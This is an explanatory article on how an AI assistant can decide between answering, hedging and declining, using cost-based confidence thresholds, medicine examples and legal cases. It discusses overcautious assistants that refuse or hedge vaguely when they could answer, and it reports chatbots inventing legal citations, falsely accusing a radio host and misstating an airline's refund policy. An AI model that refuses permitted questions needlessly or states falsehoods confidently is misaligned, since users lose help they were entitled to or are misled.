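# When an AI assistant should commit to an answer, hedge or decline

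## The choice between answering, hedging and declining

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to converse in ordinary language. It can reply fluently to nearly any question, including many it has no good basis for answering. Researchers call a plausible but false reply a hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, because a model that is unsure can decline to answer. It can also answer and say how unsure it is. A wrong answer can mislead the user, but a cautious reply can withhold something the user needed. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm an error or a missing answer would do.

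### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone takes a low-dose aspirin every day, on a doctor's advice, to help prevent a heart attack. They have a headache and ask an assistant whether they can also take ibuprofen.

In *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that ibuprofen can interfere with the anti-clotting effect by which aspirin protects the heart. It advised people on ordinary low-dose aspirin to take a 400 mg dose of ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after the aspirin or at least eight hours before it. It thought an occasional ibuprofen carried little risk. It made no recommendation for enteric-coated aspirin, which the body absorbs later, because it said the data did not support one.

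An assistant might reply in any of these ways:

- "Yes. Take the ibuprofen at least half an hour after the aspirin."
- "Very likely yes for a single ibuprofen, if your aspirin is the ordinary kind and you take it at least half an hour earlier. If the tablet is coated, that timing may not work, so ask a pharmacist."
- "Some medicines can interact, and everyone is different, so it is important to be careful."
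- "I don't know whether those two are safe together. A pharmacist could tell you."

The plain "Yes" commits, meaning that it gives a definite answer that someone can check and find wrong. The user gets an instruction to act on at once, and no other reply serves them better if it is right, but nothing in it warns them if it is wrong. A user with coated tablets would follow the timing and might lose some of the aspirin's protection without finding out. The standard for marking the answer is also debatable. The FDA's *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together*, a page for patients, describes using both as all right and recommends asking a doctor about the timing. The ibuprofen edition of *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's National Health Service, tells people not to combine them without first talking to a pharmacist or doctor, because the pair may cause more side effects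 such as stomach ache. A grader using the American page would probably pass the "Yes", while one using the British page might well fail it.

The reply that starts "Very likely yes" is an informative hedge, which gives a best guess along with how likely it is or what it depends on. The user gets the same instruction, plus the one fact worth checking on the packet. But they have to decide what to do about the doubt, and some people will skim past the conditions to the word "yes". The assistant can give the likelihood as a number or in words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes phrases like "I think" the default and reserves percentages for users or developers who ask for them.

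A vague hedge is a reply so general that no outcome would show it to be wrong. If a user asks about aspirin, "Some medicines can interact" is true whether or not they come to harm. It tells them nothing about aspirin, but they may think they have had advice. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI marks as a violation the reply that it is "hard to say" and all speculation, and accepts a reply that gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's corresponding document for Claude, calls deliberate vagueness meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice". Whether a vague reply fits that description depends on the motive, which is seldom clear from the wording. The model may have had no better answer, or it may have had a good one and given the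 vague one because vagueness scores better.

An assistant that says "I don't know" is abstaining, which means giving no answer because it is not sure enough. The reply is honest if the assistant really is that unsure, and it points the user to someone who can help. But the user is no better informed, and with the pharmacy shut for the night, they may take the ibuprofen anyway. If the assistant could have answered well, the user has missed out on a good answer for no reason.

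Researchers often use "abstention" more loosely than this. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a spectrum of behaviours that includes expressing uncertainty and refusing a harmful request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of test questions that often have no definite answer, also counts partial answers and replies with caveats as abstentions. Definitions this broad can put three of the four aspirin replies in one category, although a user would find them very different.

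### Confidence, calibration and coverage

An assistant's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Confidence is useful for deciding whether to answer only if it is related to how often the assistant's answers are right.

Say the assistant has to answer all ten and give its confidence each time. On five questions it reports 80 percent, and it gets four of them right. On the other five it reports 40 percent and gets two right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, and here the agreement is exact. Had the assistant reported 80 percent on all ten and scored the same six, it would have been overconfident. (Ten questions are far too few to measure calibration in practice, since one lucky guess moves the result a long way.)

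When an assistant can abstain, two more measures apply. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

| What the assistant answers | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten questions | 6 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Only the five at 80 percent confidence | 4 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

Abstaining on the harder half cuts the error rate from 40 to 20 percent, but two of the five withheld answers would have been right. The same tradeoff appears in older work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and can sometimes decline to answer. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes how rejecting more cases can lower selective risk (the error rate on the cases answered) but also reduces coverage (the share of cases answered). Neither figure means much without the other, since an assistant that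 answers one easy question in ten and gets it right has a selective risk of zero but coverage of only 10 percent.

A selective risk of 20 percent also means that one of the five answers is wrong, and the user cannot see which one. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls an error a "silent" failure when the system has judged the answer good enough to release.

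Good calibration is not enough for an assistant to decide when to abstain. The assistant got six of the ten questions right, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had reported 60 percent confidence on each. But it could not have used those identical numbers to choose which questions to skip. For that, its confidence needs to be higher on the answers that turn out right than on those that turn out wrong.

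The everyday sense of "calibrated" is easy to confuse with the statistical one. Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and also to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model could meet the second request perfectly, reporting 90 percent whenever its internal estimate was 90 percent, and still be right only half the time.

Vague hedges complicate these measurements. Suppose the assistant commits on its five surer questions and gives vague replies to the rest. A careless grader who counts every reply as an answer, but only false statements as errors, would report 100 percent coverage and a selective risk of 10 percent. Those figures look much better than either row of the table, even though the user has received the same four right answers and one wrong answer as in the second row.

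### Three reasons for not answering

An assistant may hedge or decline because it does not know the answer, because the question as posed has no definite answer, or because the request is off limits. These reasons are worth distinguishing because each calls for a different remedy. Wen and colleagues sort the research similarly, by the model's knowledge, the query and human values.

Missing knowledge is the simplest case. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind its work on hallucination, and getting three different dates, all wrong. Plenty of people know Kalai's birthday, but the chatbot lacked that information. A web search might have supplied it, as it might supply facts that changed after the model's training ended.

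More knowledge does not help when the question is incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The owner has not mentioned the dog's weight, and even a vet could not work out the dose without it. The assistant can ask for the weight. It can also commit to what is already known, that the dose is 5 mg for every kilogram the dog weighs. The same benchmark includes questions that depend on personal viewpoint, questions nobody has settled, and questions built on a false premise. When a premise is false, the assistant should often say so definitely. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

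Some missing details are harder to notice. For example, adults can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together, according to the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* for paracetamol. For children, the NHS's *Taking paracetamol for children with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises against giving both at the same time unless the child's doctor or nurse has said otherwise. An assistant that just replies "yes" when asked whether the two can be combined has assumed the patient is an adult without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that a model that answers a question without establishing what the question refers to is choosing an interpretation.

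Sometimes it is fine for an assistant to guess what the user means, provided it admits that it is guessing. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume Rochester, New York, and mention that it can switch if the user meant another one. Stopping to ask would be a nuisance. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. The *Model Spec* rejects both a guess that it looks like ibuprofen and a bare "I can't answer that".

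A policy refusal is a separate case, in which the assistant declines because someone has judged the request harmful or forbidden, whether or not the model could answer correctly. If a shop barred its assistant from discussing medicines, the assistant would decline the aspirin question, and neither a better model nor a more detailed question would change that.

But a policy refusal and an abstention can have the same wording, such as "I can't help with that." In rare cases this is intentional. OpenAI instructs the assistant to reply as if it did not know when a straight answer would reveal protected information. In one example, a user probes for confirmation that certain chemicals combine into a weapon, and the approved reply is that the assistant is not aware of any such application. It would be a mistake to count that reply as an honest "I don't know." *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of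 Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which looks at how models represent refusals internally, also argues against treating refusal as a single behaviour.

The choice between committing, hedging and abstaining depends on how much the assistant knows and whether the question has a determinate answer. Policy refusals follow separate rules and matter here mainly because people can mistake them for abstentions.

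### Why one level of caution does not suit every use

Imagine the assistant is 80 percent sure of an answer, and well calibrated. Should it commit?

In a trivia game, a player should surely guess rather than pass, because a wrong answer loses a point at most and passing always scores nothing. If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making. OpenAI gives the example of a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which is better than the certain zero for "I don't know".

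Suppose someone asks how many paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* gives the usual dose as one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, with a maximum of eight tablets. At 80 percent confidence, one in five answers of this sort would be wrong, which would be acceptable in a quiz but is far too high for a question about dosage. Some of those errors would be fairly harmless. An answer that is too low leaves somebody with a headache, and the NHS's *About paracetamol for adults* says that one extra dose is unlikely to cause problems. But taking too much can damage the liver, and someone who is also taking a cold remedy may be getting more paracetamol than they realise.

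High stakes raise the confidence an assistant needs before answering, but it will have that confidence on many high-stakes questions, so it should not avoid dosage questions altogether. The paracetamol limit is printed on packets and repeated on many websites, so a good model may be close to certain of it, and should then state the limit without hedging. Declining does less harm to a user who has the packet in hand than to one who threw it away.

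No single confidence threshold will therefore suit every use. If the assistant from the ten-question quiz answered only when it was at least 90 percent sure, which might be reasonable for doses, it would answer none of the quiz questions. If it answered questions about doses at the confidence level that suits a quiz, it would regularly give wrong doses. Leaving out how bad a wrong answer would be does not solve the problem. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a rule for committing that doesn't use this information, and the rule in effect treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. That might be fine for some uses, but it is much too lenient for paracetamol doses.

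OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also calls for more caution when the stakes are high. The ranking seems sensible, but an assistant that is 80 percent sure of an answer can't decide from the ranking alone whether to give it. The assistant also needs to know how much better a right answer is than no answer, and how much worse a wrong one is. Those differences set the threshold, the probability of being right above which answering is worth more than abstaining.

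## How the costs of error set a confidence threshold

The rule for turning costs into a threshold comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern-recognition machines, early classifiers that could reject an unclear input. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting. As Hellman and Raviv summarise it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), the machine rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. An assistant faces the same choice when it decides whether to abstain.

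### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and an abstention scores 0. L is the error penalty, so if L = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three correct ones. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best answer is correct.

If the assistant answers, it earns 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Its average score is

p − (1 − p)L

If it abstains, it scores 0. So answering is at least as good as abstaining when

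p − (1 − p)L ≥ 0

Multiplying out the bracket gives p + pL − L ≥ 0, which is the same as p(1 + L) ≥ L. Dividing both sides by 1 + L gives the threshold:

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

The table applies this to an assistant that is 80 percent sure of its answer.

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score for answering at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
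| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

Very high thresholds require very large penalties. Solving the formula for L gives L = t / (1 − t), so a threshold of 0.99 corresponds to L = 99. A company that tells its assistant to answer only when it is at least 95 percent sure is acting as if one wrong answer cancelled out 19 right ones.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the same threshold for language models and calculate the expected loss from ignoring it. A wrong choice between answering and abstaining loses, on average, 1 + L times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. At L = 9, the threshold is 90 percent, so an assistant that answers at 88 percent confidence loses an average of only 0.2 points, while one that answers at 50 percent loses 4. Small mistakes about confidence therefore matter little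 near the threshold, and large ones matter more as the penalty grows.

The confidence threshold depends on the costs of error, so it must change when they do. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold an economic quantity and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when those costs change.

### When declining has a cost too

Scoring an abstention as 0 treats it as harmless. Often it isn't, as with the aspirin user whose pharmacy has closed for the night. Let C_R be the refusal cost, the loss from declining a question that the assistant could have answered. Abstaining now scores −C_R, so the assistant should answer when

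p(1 + L) − L ≥ −C_R

which rearranges to

p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for its 15,000 test questions, each with its own error penalty. At L = 9, a penalty of 2 for declining lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The assistant that is 80 percent sure should now answer, because answering loses it one point on average and declining loses it two.

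The formula compares two gaps. A right answer beats declining by 1 + C_R, which is 3 here, and declining beats a wrong answer by L − C_R, which is 7. The threshold is the second gap divided by the sum of the two, or 7/10. Only the gaps matter, so a designer can use any convenient scale. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) considers software that routes help-desk requests, and assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct routing, 1 to handing the ticket to a person and 5 to a wrong routing. The gaps are 1 and 4, so the software should route a ticket itself only when it is at least 80 percent sure.

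If the penalty for refusing is at least as large as the penalty for an error, the threshold falls to zero or below. The assistant should then answer everything, however poor its guess, because being wrong is no worse than saying nothing. That might be true of a quiz that deducts points for skipped questions, but it is hard to believe of a question about a medicine, where a user who gets no answer at least knows they don't have one.

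Lei and colleagues mainly use a refusal cost of C_R = 2, which implies that an assistant should always answer a question whose error penalty is 2 or less. A leaderboard of this kind depends partly on the refusal cost chosen. When Lei and colleagues recomputed their ranking of 20 models for refusal costs from 0 to 64, the order was fairly stable between 0.5 and 4, changed more noticeably at 8 and changed substantially from 16 upwards. High refusal costs favoured the models that attempted more questions.

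### Where an informative hedge fits

The choice between answering and declining leaves out the informative hedge. Suppose L = 9 and declining scores 0. A hedge scores 0.7 if its best guess is right, a little less than a plain answer, because some users will hesitate or waste time checking. If the guess is wrong, it loses 2 instead of 9, because the warning leads many users to check before they act.

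The average scores are then:

- commit: p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9
- hedge: 0.7p − 2(1 − p) = 2.7p − 2
- decline: 0

The hedge beats declining when 2.7p exceeds 2, so when p is above about 0.74. Committing beats the hedge when 10p − 9 exceeds 2.7p − 2, or 7.3p exceeds 7, so when p is above about 0.96. The assistant should therefore decline below 0.74, hedge from 0.74 to 0.96, and commit above 0.96.

| Confidence | Commit | Hedge | Decline | Best reply |
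|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3.0 | −0.38 | 0 | Decline |
| 80% | −1.0 | 0.16 | 0 | Hedge |
| 92% | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 | Hedge |
| 98% | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 | Commit |

An assistant that can hedge will do so on some questions it would otherwise have declined, such as those at 80 percent confidence, and on some it would otherwise have committed to, such as those at 92 percent. An assistant that can only answer or decline will therefore look too timid on some questions and too bold on others, and moving its single threshold can't fix both problems.

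A hedge is not always worth having, though. Say that it earns h when right and loses m when wrong, and that declining is still free. At p = L / (1 + L), committing and declining are both worth exactly 0. If the hedge is worth more than 0 at that point, it is the best reply there and for some distance on either side. If it is worth less, it is never the best reply: declining beats it at lower confidence and committing beats it at higher confidence. Its value at that point is (hL − m) / (1 + L), so the hedge has a range of its own only when

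m < hL

In the example, hL is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If a wrong hedge cost 7, because most users skimmed past the warning, the assistant should never hedge. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes would still hold, so we can't tell from the ranking whether hedging is ever worthwhile.

*CATWAY* (2026) has a similar condition for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. If the threshold for carrying out the instruction is higher than the threshold for refusing it, the robot asks in the range between them. It then never needs to compare acting directly with refusing.

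The penalty for declining can also be so high that the assistant should never decline. If the penalty were 2 in the worked case, declining would score no better than the hedge at its worst, so the assistant should hedge whenever its confidence is below 0.96. A vague hedge would not earn the same scores.

### When one kind of error is worse than the other

Some wrong answers to a question are worse than others, so a single penalty L doesn't always fit. Suppose someone photographs a mushroom they have picked and asks whether it is safe to eat. The assistant thinks it is 90 percent likely to be safe. Wrongly saying "safe" has a penalty of 100, because the mushroom could poison the user. Wrongly saying "unsafe" has a penalty of 1, for the loss of a meal. Declining has a penalty of 2, because some users who get no answer will eat the mushroom anyway.

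| Reply | Cost if safe | Cost if unsafe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's safe" | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| "It's unsafe" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Decline | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reply with the lowest expected cost is "It's unsafe", even though the assistant believes this is probably false. Declining is never the best choice with these costs, because its cost is always 2 and the cost of wrongly saying "unsafe" is only 1.

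*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general recipe, which is to list the cost of each prediction under each possible truth and choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. This can mean choosing a prediction that is probably false. For many programs this is harmless. If a bank's software blocks a large card payment that is probably genuine, it has taken an action and hasn't told anyone a falsehood. But if an assistant calls a mushroom unsafe because it has a 10% chance of being poisonous, people take the reply as a statement of fact. They may repeat it to someone compiling a list of edible local species, for whom it would be wrong nine times in ten.

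The assistant should separate its belief from its recommendation. It can say, "This is perhaps 90 percent likely to be an edible species, but I'd advise against eating it, because a one in ten chance of poisoning is far too high." This answer states the probability truthfully and recommends the action with the least expected harm.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, build their work around this separation. They consider a choice between acting and holding back. Acting when the event in question turns out to be false costs c_FP, and holding back when it is true costs c_FN. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The two are equal at

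p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In the mushroom example, acting means eating it. With c_FP at 100 and c_FN at 1, the user should be more than 99 percent sure that the mushroom is safe before eating it. Asymmetric costs can also favour acting on something improbable. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, offering a student unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is about 9 percent. An adviser should therefore offer help to a student with a 10 percent chance of dropping out, but need not claim that the student is likely to leave.

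Their experiments suggest that small language models struggle to keep the two apart. They took cases from 20 datasets in fields such as finance and medicine, and first asked each of six models for a probability without mentioning costs. Then they presented the same evidence with various costs and asked for both a probability and an action. The probability should have stayed the same because the evidence had not changed. But before extra training, the models changed their stated probabilities when costs were included, and chose actions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just stated. The researchers then trained the models on their own original probabilities, paired with the action that each probability and set of costs implied. This made the models substantially more coherent, including on kinds of data left out of the training. The training did not aim to make the probabilities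 accurate, so a model could pass with a badly mistaken belief as long as it kept to it.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims by splitting each into conditions and comparing them with the evidence. The system is built on the assumption that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one. It therefore refutes a claim if the evidence contradicts even one critical condition, but supports a claim only if there is evidence for every critical condition. That seems a sensible bias for screening claims about treatments, but a reader who sees only "refuted" can't tell how much of the verdict came from the evidence and how much from this bias.

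### When to look something up or ask

An assistant can often reduce its uncertainty by searching the web, reading a document or asking the user a question. Each of these takes time, money or the user's patience.

Take a search that is certain to find the right answer, at a price c on the same scale as the other payoffs. The assistant will end up with 1 − c. Without the search it would get the better of committing and abstaining, so the search is worth its price when c is less than 1 minus that score. If the assistant would otherwise have committed, the condition is

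c < 1 − [p − (1 − p)L] = (1 − p)(1 + L)

At 95 percent confidence, the search is worth up to 0.5 if L = 9 and up to 0.05 in a quiz with no penalty. If the assistant would otherwise have abstained, the search is worth up to 1 + C_R, since it replaces a refusal with a right answer.

In a weaker check, a pharmacist might tell the assistant whether its proposed answer is right without supplying another one. If declining scores zero, the assistant will answer when the pharmacist confirms the answer and decline otherwise, which scores p − c on average. That beats declining without a check when p > c, and committing without one when (1 − p)L > c. With c = 0.3 and L = 9, the check is worth making between 30 and about 97 percent confidence. Below that range the answer is too unlikely to be right to justify checking, and above it the risk of error is too small.

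Doctors face a similar decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease, one at which a test becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the upper cutoff to AI answers that a person could review before release. Review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. If the chance of a fault is 30 percent, review is worthwhile at a cost of 20 percent of that loss but not at 40 percent.

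In practice most sources are imperfect, and checking one is only worthwhile if it could change the reply. Suppose L = 3, so that the threshold is 75 percent, and the assistant is 90 percent sure. If a particular website could only raise its confidence to 95 percent or lower it to 80 percent, the assistant would answer the same way whatever it found, so it has no reason to look.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for assistants that can question the user. For each candidate question, the assistant considers the possible replies, estimates how likely each is, and works out how good its best action would be after each one. The question's value is the average of those results, weighted by likelihood, minus the value of the best action available now. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking, picks the question with the highest remaining value,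 and stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. In one setting that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. A fixed threshold does badly there because it requires the same confidence for a diagnosis as for an animal guess. However, the procedure looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

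The assistant also still has to decide what to do after the user replies, so the full cost of asking is the cost of the question plus the expected cost of whatever follows the reply, as *CATWAY*'s calculation reflects. Sometimes a hedge works as well at a lower cost. If the assistant doesn't know whether a question about combining paracetamol and ibuprofen concerns an adult or a child, it could give the advice for each instead of asking, which would save the user a wait.

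### What the rule assumes

These calculations take the costs as given, but people may disagree about them, or nobody may have worked them out. Yamin and colleagues tested how models respond to a missing cost by replacing one of the costs with an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as how long an intervention takes. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the right response is to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. An assistant can do the same in conversation by telling the user how likely something is and leaving the choice to them.

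Designers who can't state the costs often set a target for the error rate instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three goals: minimising total cost, answering as many questions as possible within a cap on selective risk (the average error on answered questions), and minimising selective risk while answering a required share of questions. They prove that the best strategy has the same form for all three. The system answers when its expected error is below a cutoff, declines when it is above, and may need to choose at random when it is exactly at the cutoff.

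The cutoffs can differ, however, because a cap on the average error rate may let through answers that are individually too uncertain. Suppose an assistant is 95 percent sure on half its questions and 70 percent sure on the rest, and its designers cap selective risk at 20 percent. If it answers everything, the surer answers keep its overall error rate down to 17.5 percent, so the cap permits all the 70 percent answers. But if the designers chose 20 percent because they think a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, and a right answer earns one point, each 70 percent answer loses half a point on average.

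The rule also needs a usable p, but p doesn't have to be perfectly calibrated. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors matter when they put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, at L = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so an assistant that reports 95 percent confidence on answers that are right only 80 percent of the time will commit to all of them and lose an average of one point per answer.

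The help-desk study includes an example of the opposite mistake, an older, non-LLM classifier that was underconfident. The study's costs imply a threshold of 0.80, but the researchers chose this classifier's threshold by trying several on past tickets. A threshold of 0.60 had the lowest average cost, 0.461 per ticket, compared with 0.537 at 0.80. This is consistent with Chow's rule, because a reported confidence of 0.60 meant a higher chance of being right. For the lower threshold to cost less, the classifier must have been right on more than 80 percent of the tickets where it reported between 60 and 80 percent confidence.

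When the errors in p vary from one kind of answer to another, a single threshold can't correct for them. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal when the probabilities are estimates, and propose a separate threshold for each class. On satellite-style images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same rejection rate. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used for scoring, and five adjustable numbers will nearly always fit a dataset better than one. Even so, an assistant that is overconfident about medicines and underconfident about geography needs different cutoffs for the two. *Removable Defects* cites a stronger result,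 that for some restricted systems no threshold on their own confidence is optimal, so a separate detector has to decide when to hand over.

Finally, the rule treats each question by itself, which assumes that the value of one answer doesn't depend on the others. Errors don't have to be statistically independent, since average losses add up the same way whether mistakes come singly or in clusters. But the rule can mislead when one wrong step ruins a whole task. Suppose an assistant is 95 percent sure of each step in a ten-step task of this kind. At L = 9, every step passes the threshold of 0.9, but if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 60 percent. The assistant should apply the threshold to the task as a whole, and since 60 percent falls below it, the assistant should check something before going ahead.

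Questions can also compete for the same limited help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. Asking about one task uses attention that another may need, while searching leaves the person free. Refusals compete similarly if all the users the assistant turns away go to the same support desk. Lei and colleagues show that limiting the number of unnecessary refusals is mathematically equivalent to giving each one a fixed cost. If the desk can take 20 such cases a day but would get 50 with C_R at zero, the designers can raise C_R until it gets only 20. The assistant can then judge each question separately again, at a lower threshold.

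## Who bears the costs and who sets them

Wrong answers and missing answers often harm different people. The user acts on the reply. The deployer, the company that offers the assistant on its website or in its app, may have to pay compensation if the reply was wrong. Sometimes a third person is harmed, such as someone the assistant falsely accuses of a crime. Each of them could fill in the threshold formula honestly and get a different result.

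### One question, two thresholds

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant whether they can still get a refund. A wrong answer would hurt the customer about as much as a right one would help, so L = 1. Without an answer, the customer faces a long wait on the phone, so C_R = 0.5. The customer's threshold is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 1), or 25 percent.

If the assistant answers wrongly, the airline might have to honour a refund it never meant to offer, so its L is 19. A refusal does the airline little harm, because the customer will either phone or give up, so its C_R is 0.1. The airline's confidence threshold for answering is therefore (19 − 0.1) / (1 + 19), or 94.5 percent.

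Between those two figures, the customer wants an answer and the airline wants the assistant to decline. At 60 percent confidence, answering is worth 0.2 to the customer on average, compared with −0.5 for declining. For the airline, answering is worth −7 and declining −0.1. The customer's and airline's values are in different units, so they can't be added or compared directly. Each party's 1 is the value of a right answer to that party, and a right answer may matter far more to the customer. Converting everything to money shows how much this changes the result.

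| Value of a right answer | Both parties' total if right | If wrong | If declined | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 to each | £2 | −£20 | −£0.60 | 88% |
| £10 to the customer, £1 to the airline | £11 | −£29 | −£5.10 | 60% |

If £10 of the airline's £19 loss in the first row is compensation paid to the customer, it cancels out of their combined loss, and the joint threshold falls from 88 to 78 percent.

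An informative hedge can settle much of the disagreement. Suppose each party gains 0.8 points from a hedge when its best guess is right, while the customer loses 0.3 and the airline loses 2 when it is wrong. These losses are limited because many customers will check the guess before relying on it. The customer now prefers a hedge to a refusal at any confidence, and the airline prefers one above about 68 percent. The customer would still rather have a plain answer from 78 percent, and the airline only from nearly 99. But at 85 percent, the customer gives up less than a tenth of a point on average by accepting the hedge, while the airline avoids an average loss of more than two points.

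Below 68 percent the airline still wants the assistant to decline, so the airline and the customer can't both get what they want. The airline has a fair claim because it pays for broken promises and can see from its records which kinds of answer go wrong. But its refusal cost of 0.1 is low mainly because the customer does the waiting. The customer can object to that, and also knows things the airline doesn't, such as whether they plan to check the answer anyway. The customer's L of 1 is similarly incomplete because it leaves out what the airline would pay.

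It is reasonable for the airline to decide what it will promise, and for the assistant to tell the customer when it is holding back a guess. The assistant can do this by saying "I can't confirm that here, but the refunds desk can." Saying "I don't know" would be misleading if the assistant had a fairly good idea. With a general-purpose assistant, where the company has promised nothing about the subject, the consequences for the user should usually count for more.

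### Who has paid for wrong answers

The airline example has a real counterpart in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

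Whether a ruling like that justifies an L of 19 depends on how often wrong answers lead to a payout. Suppose each payout costs C$800 and a right answer saves a phone call worth C$5. If one wrong answer in 50 leads to a payout, the average wrong answer costs C$16 and L is only about 3. For L to reach 19, roughly one wrong answer in eight would have to lead to a payout, unless legal fees and bad publicity add a lot. A deployer that sets its threshold as if every wrong answer led to a payout will decline far too often.

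In other cases the user pays. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The court had good reason to hold the lawyers responsible, because they submitted the citations without checking them and then stood by them. But ChatGPT's developer paid nothing, and such errors would cost almost nothing to a developer that considered only its own liability.

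Third parties may recover nothing either. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. Warnings can therefore lower a company's legal costs, although the Air Canada ruling suggests that a link to the right information isn't always enough. Warnings do much less to protect the person named if the next reader believes the answer.

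Needless refusals lead to few complaints or lawsuits, partly because many users never find out that the assistant could have answered. A deployer that relies on these to learn about its assistant's errors will see wrong answers much more clearly than needless refusals.

### How people respond to confidence

Deployers may not be able to rely on users to catch an assistant's errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether people asked for it or were simply shown it. People with access answered more questions than people without it, gave correct answers about a third as often, and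 were nearly twice as confident.

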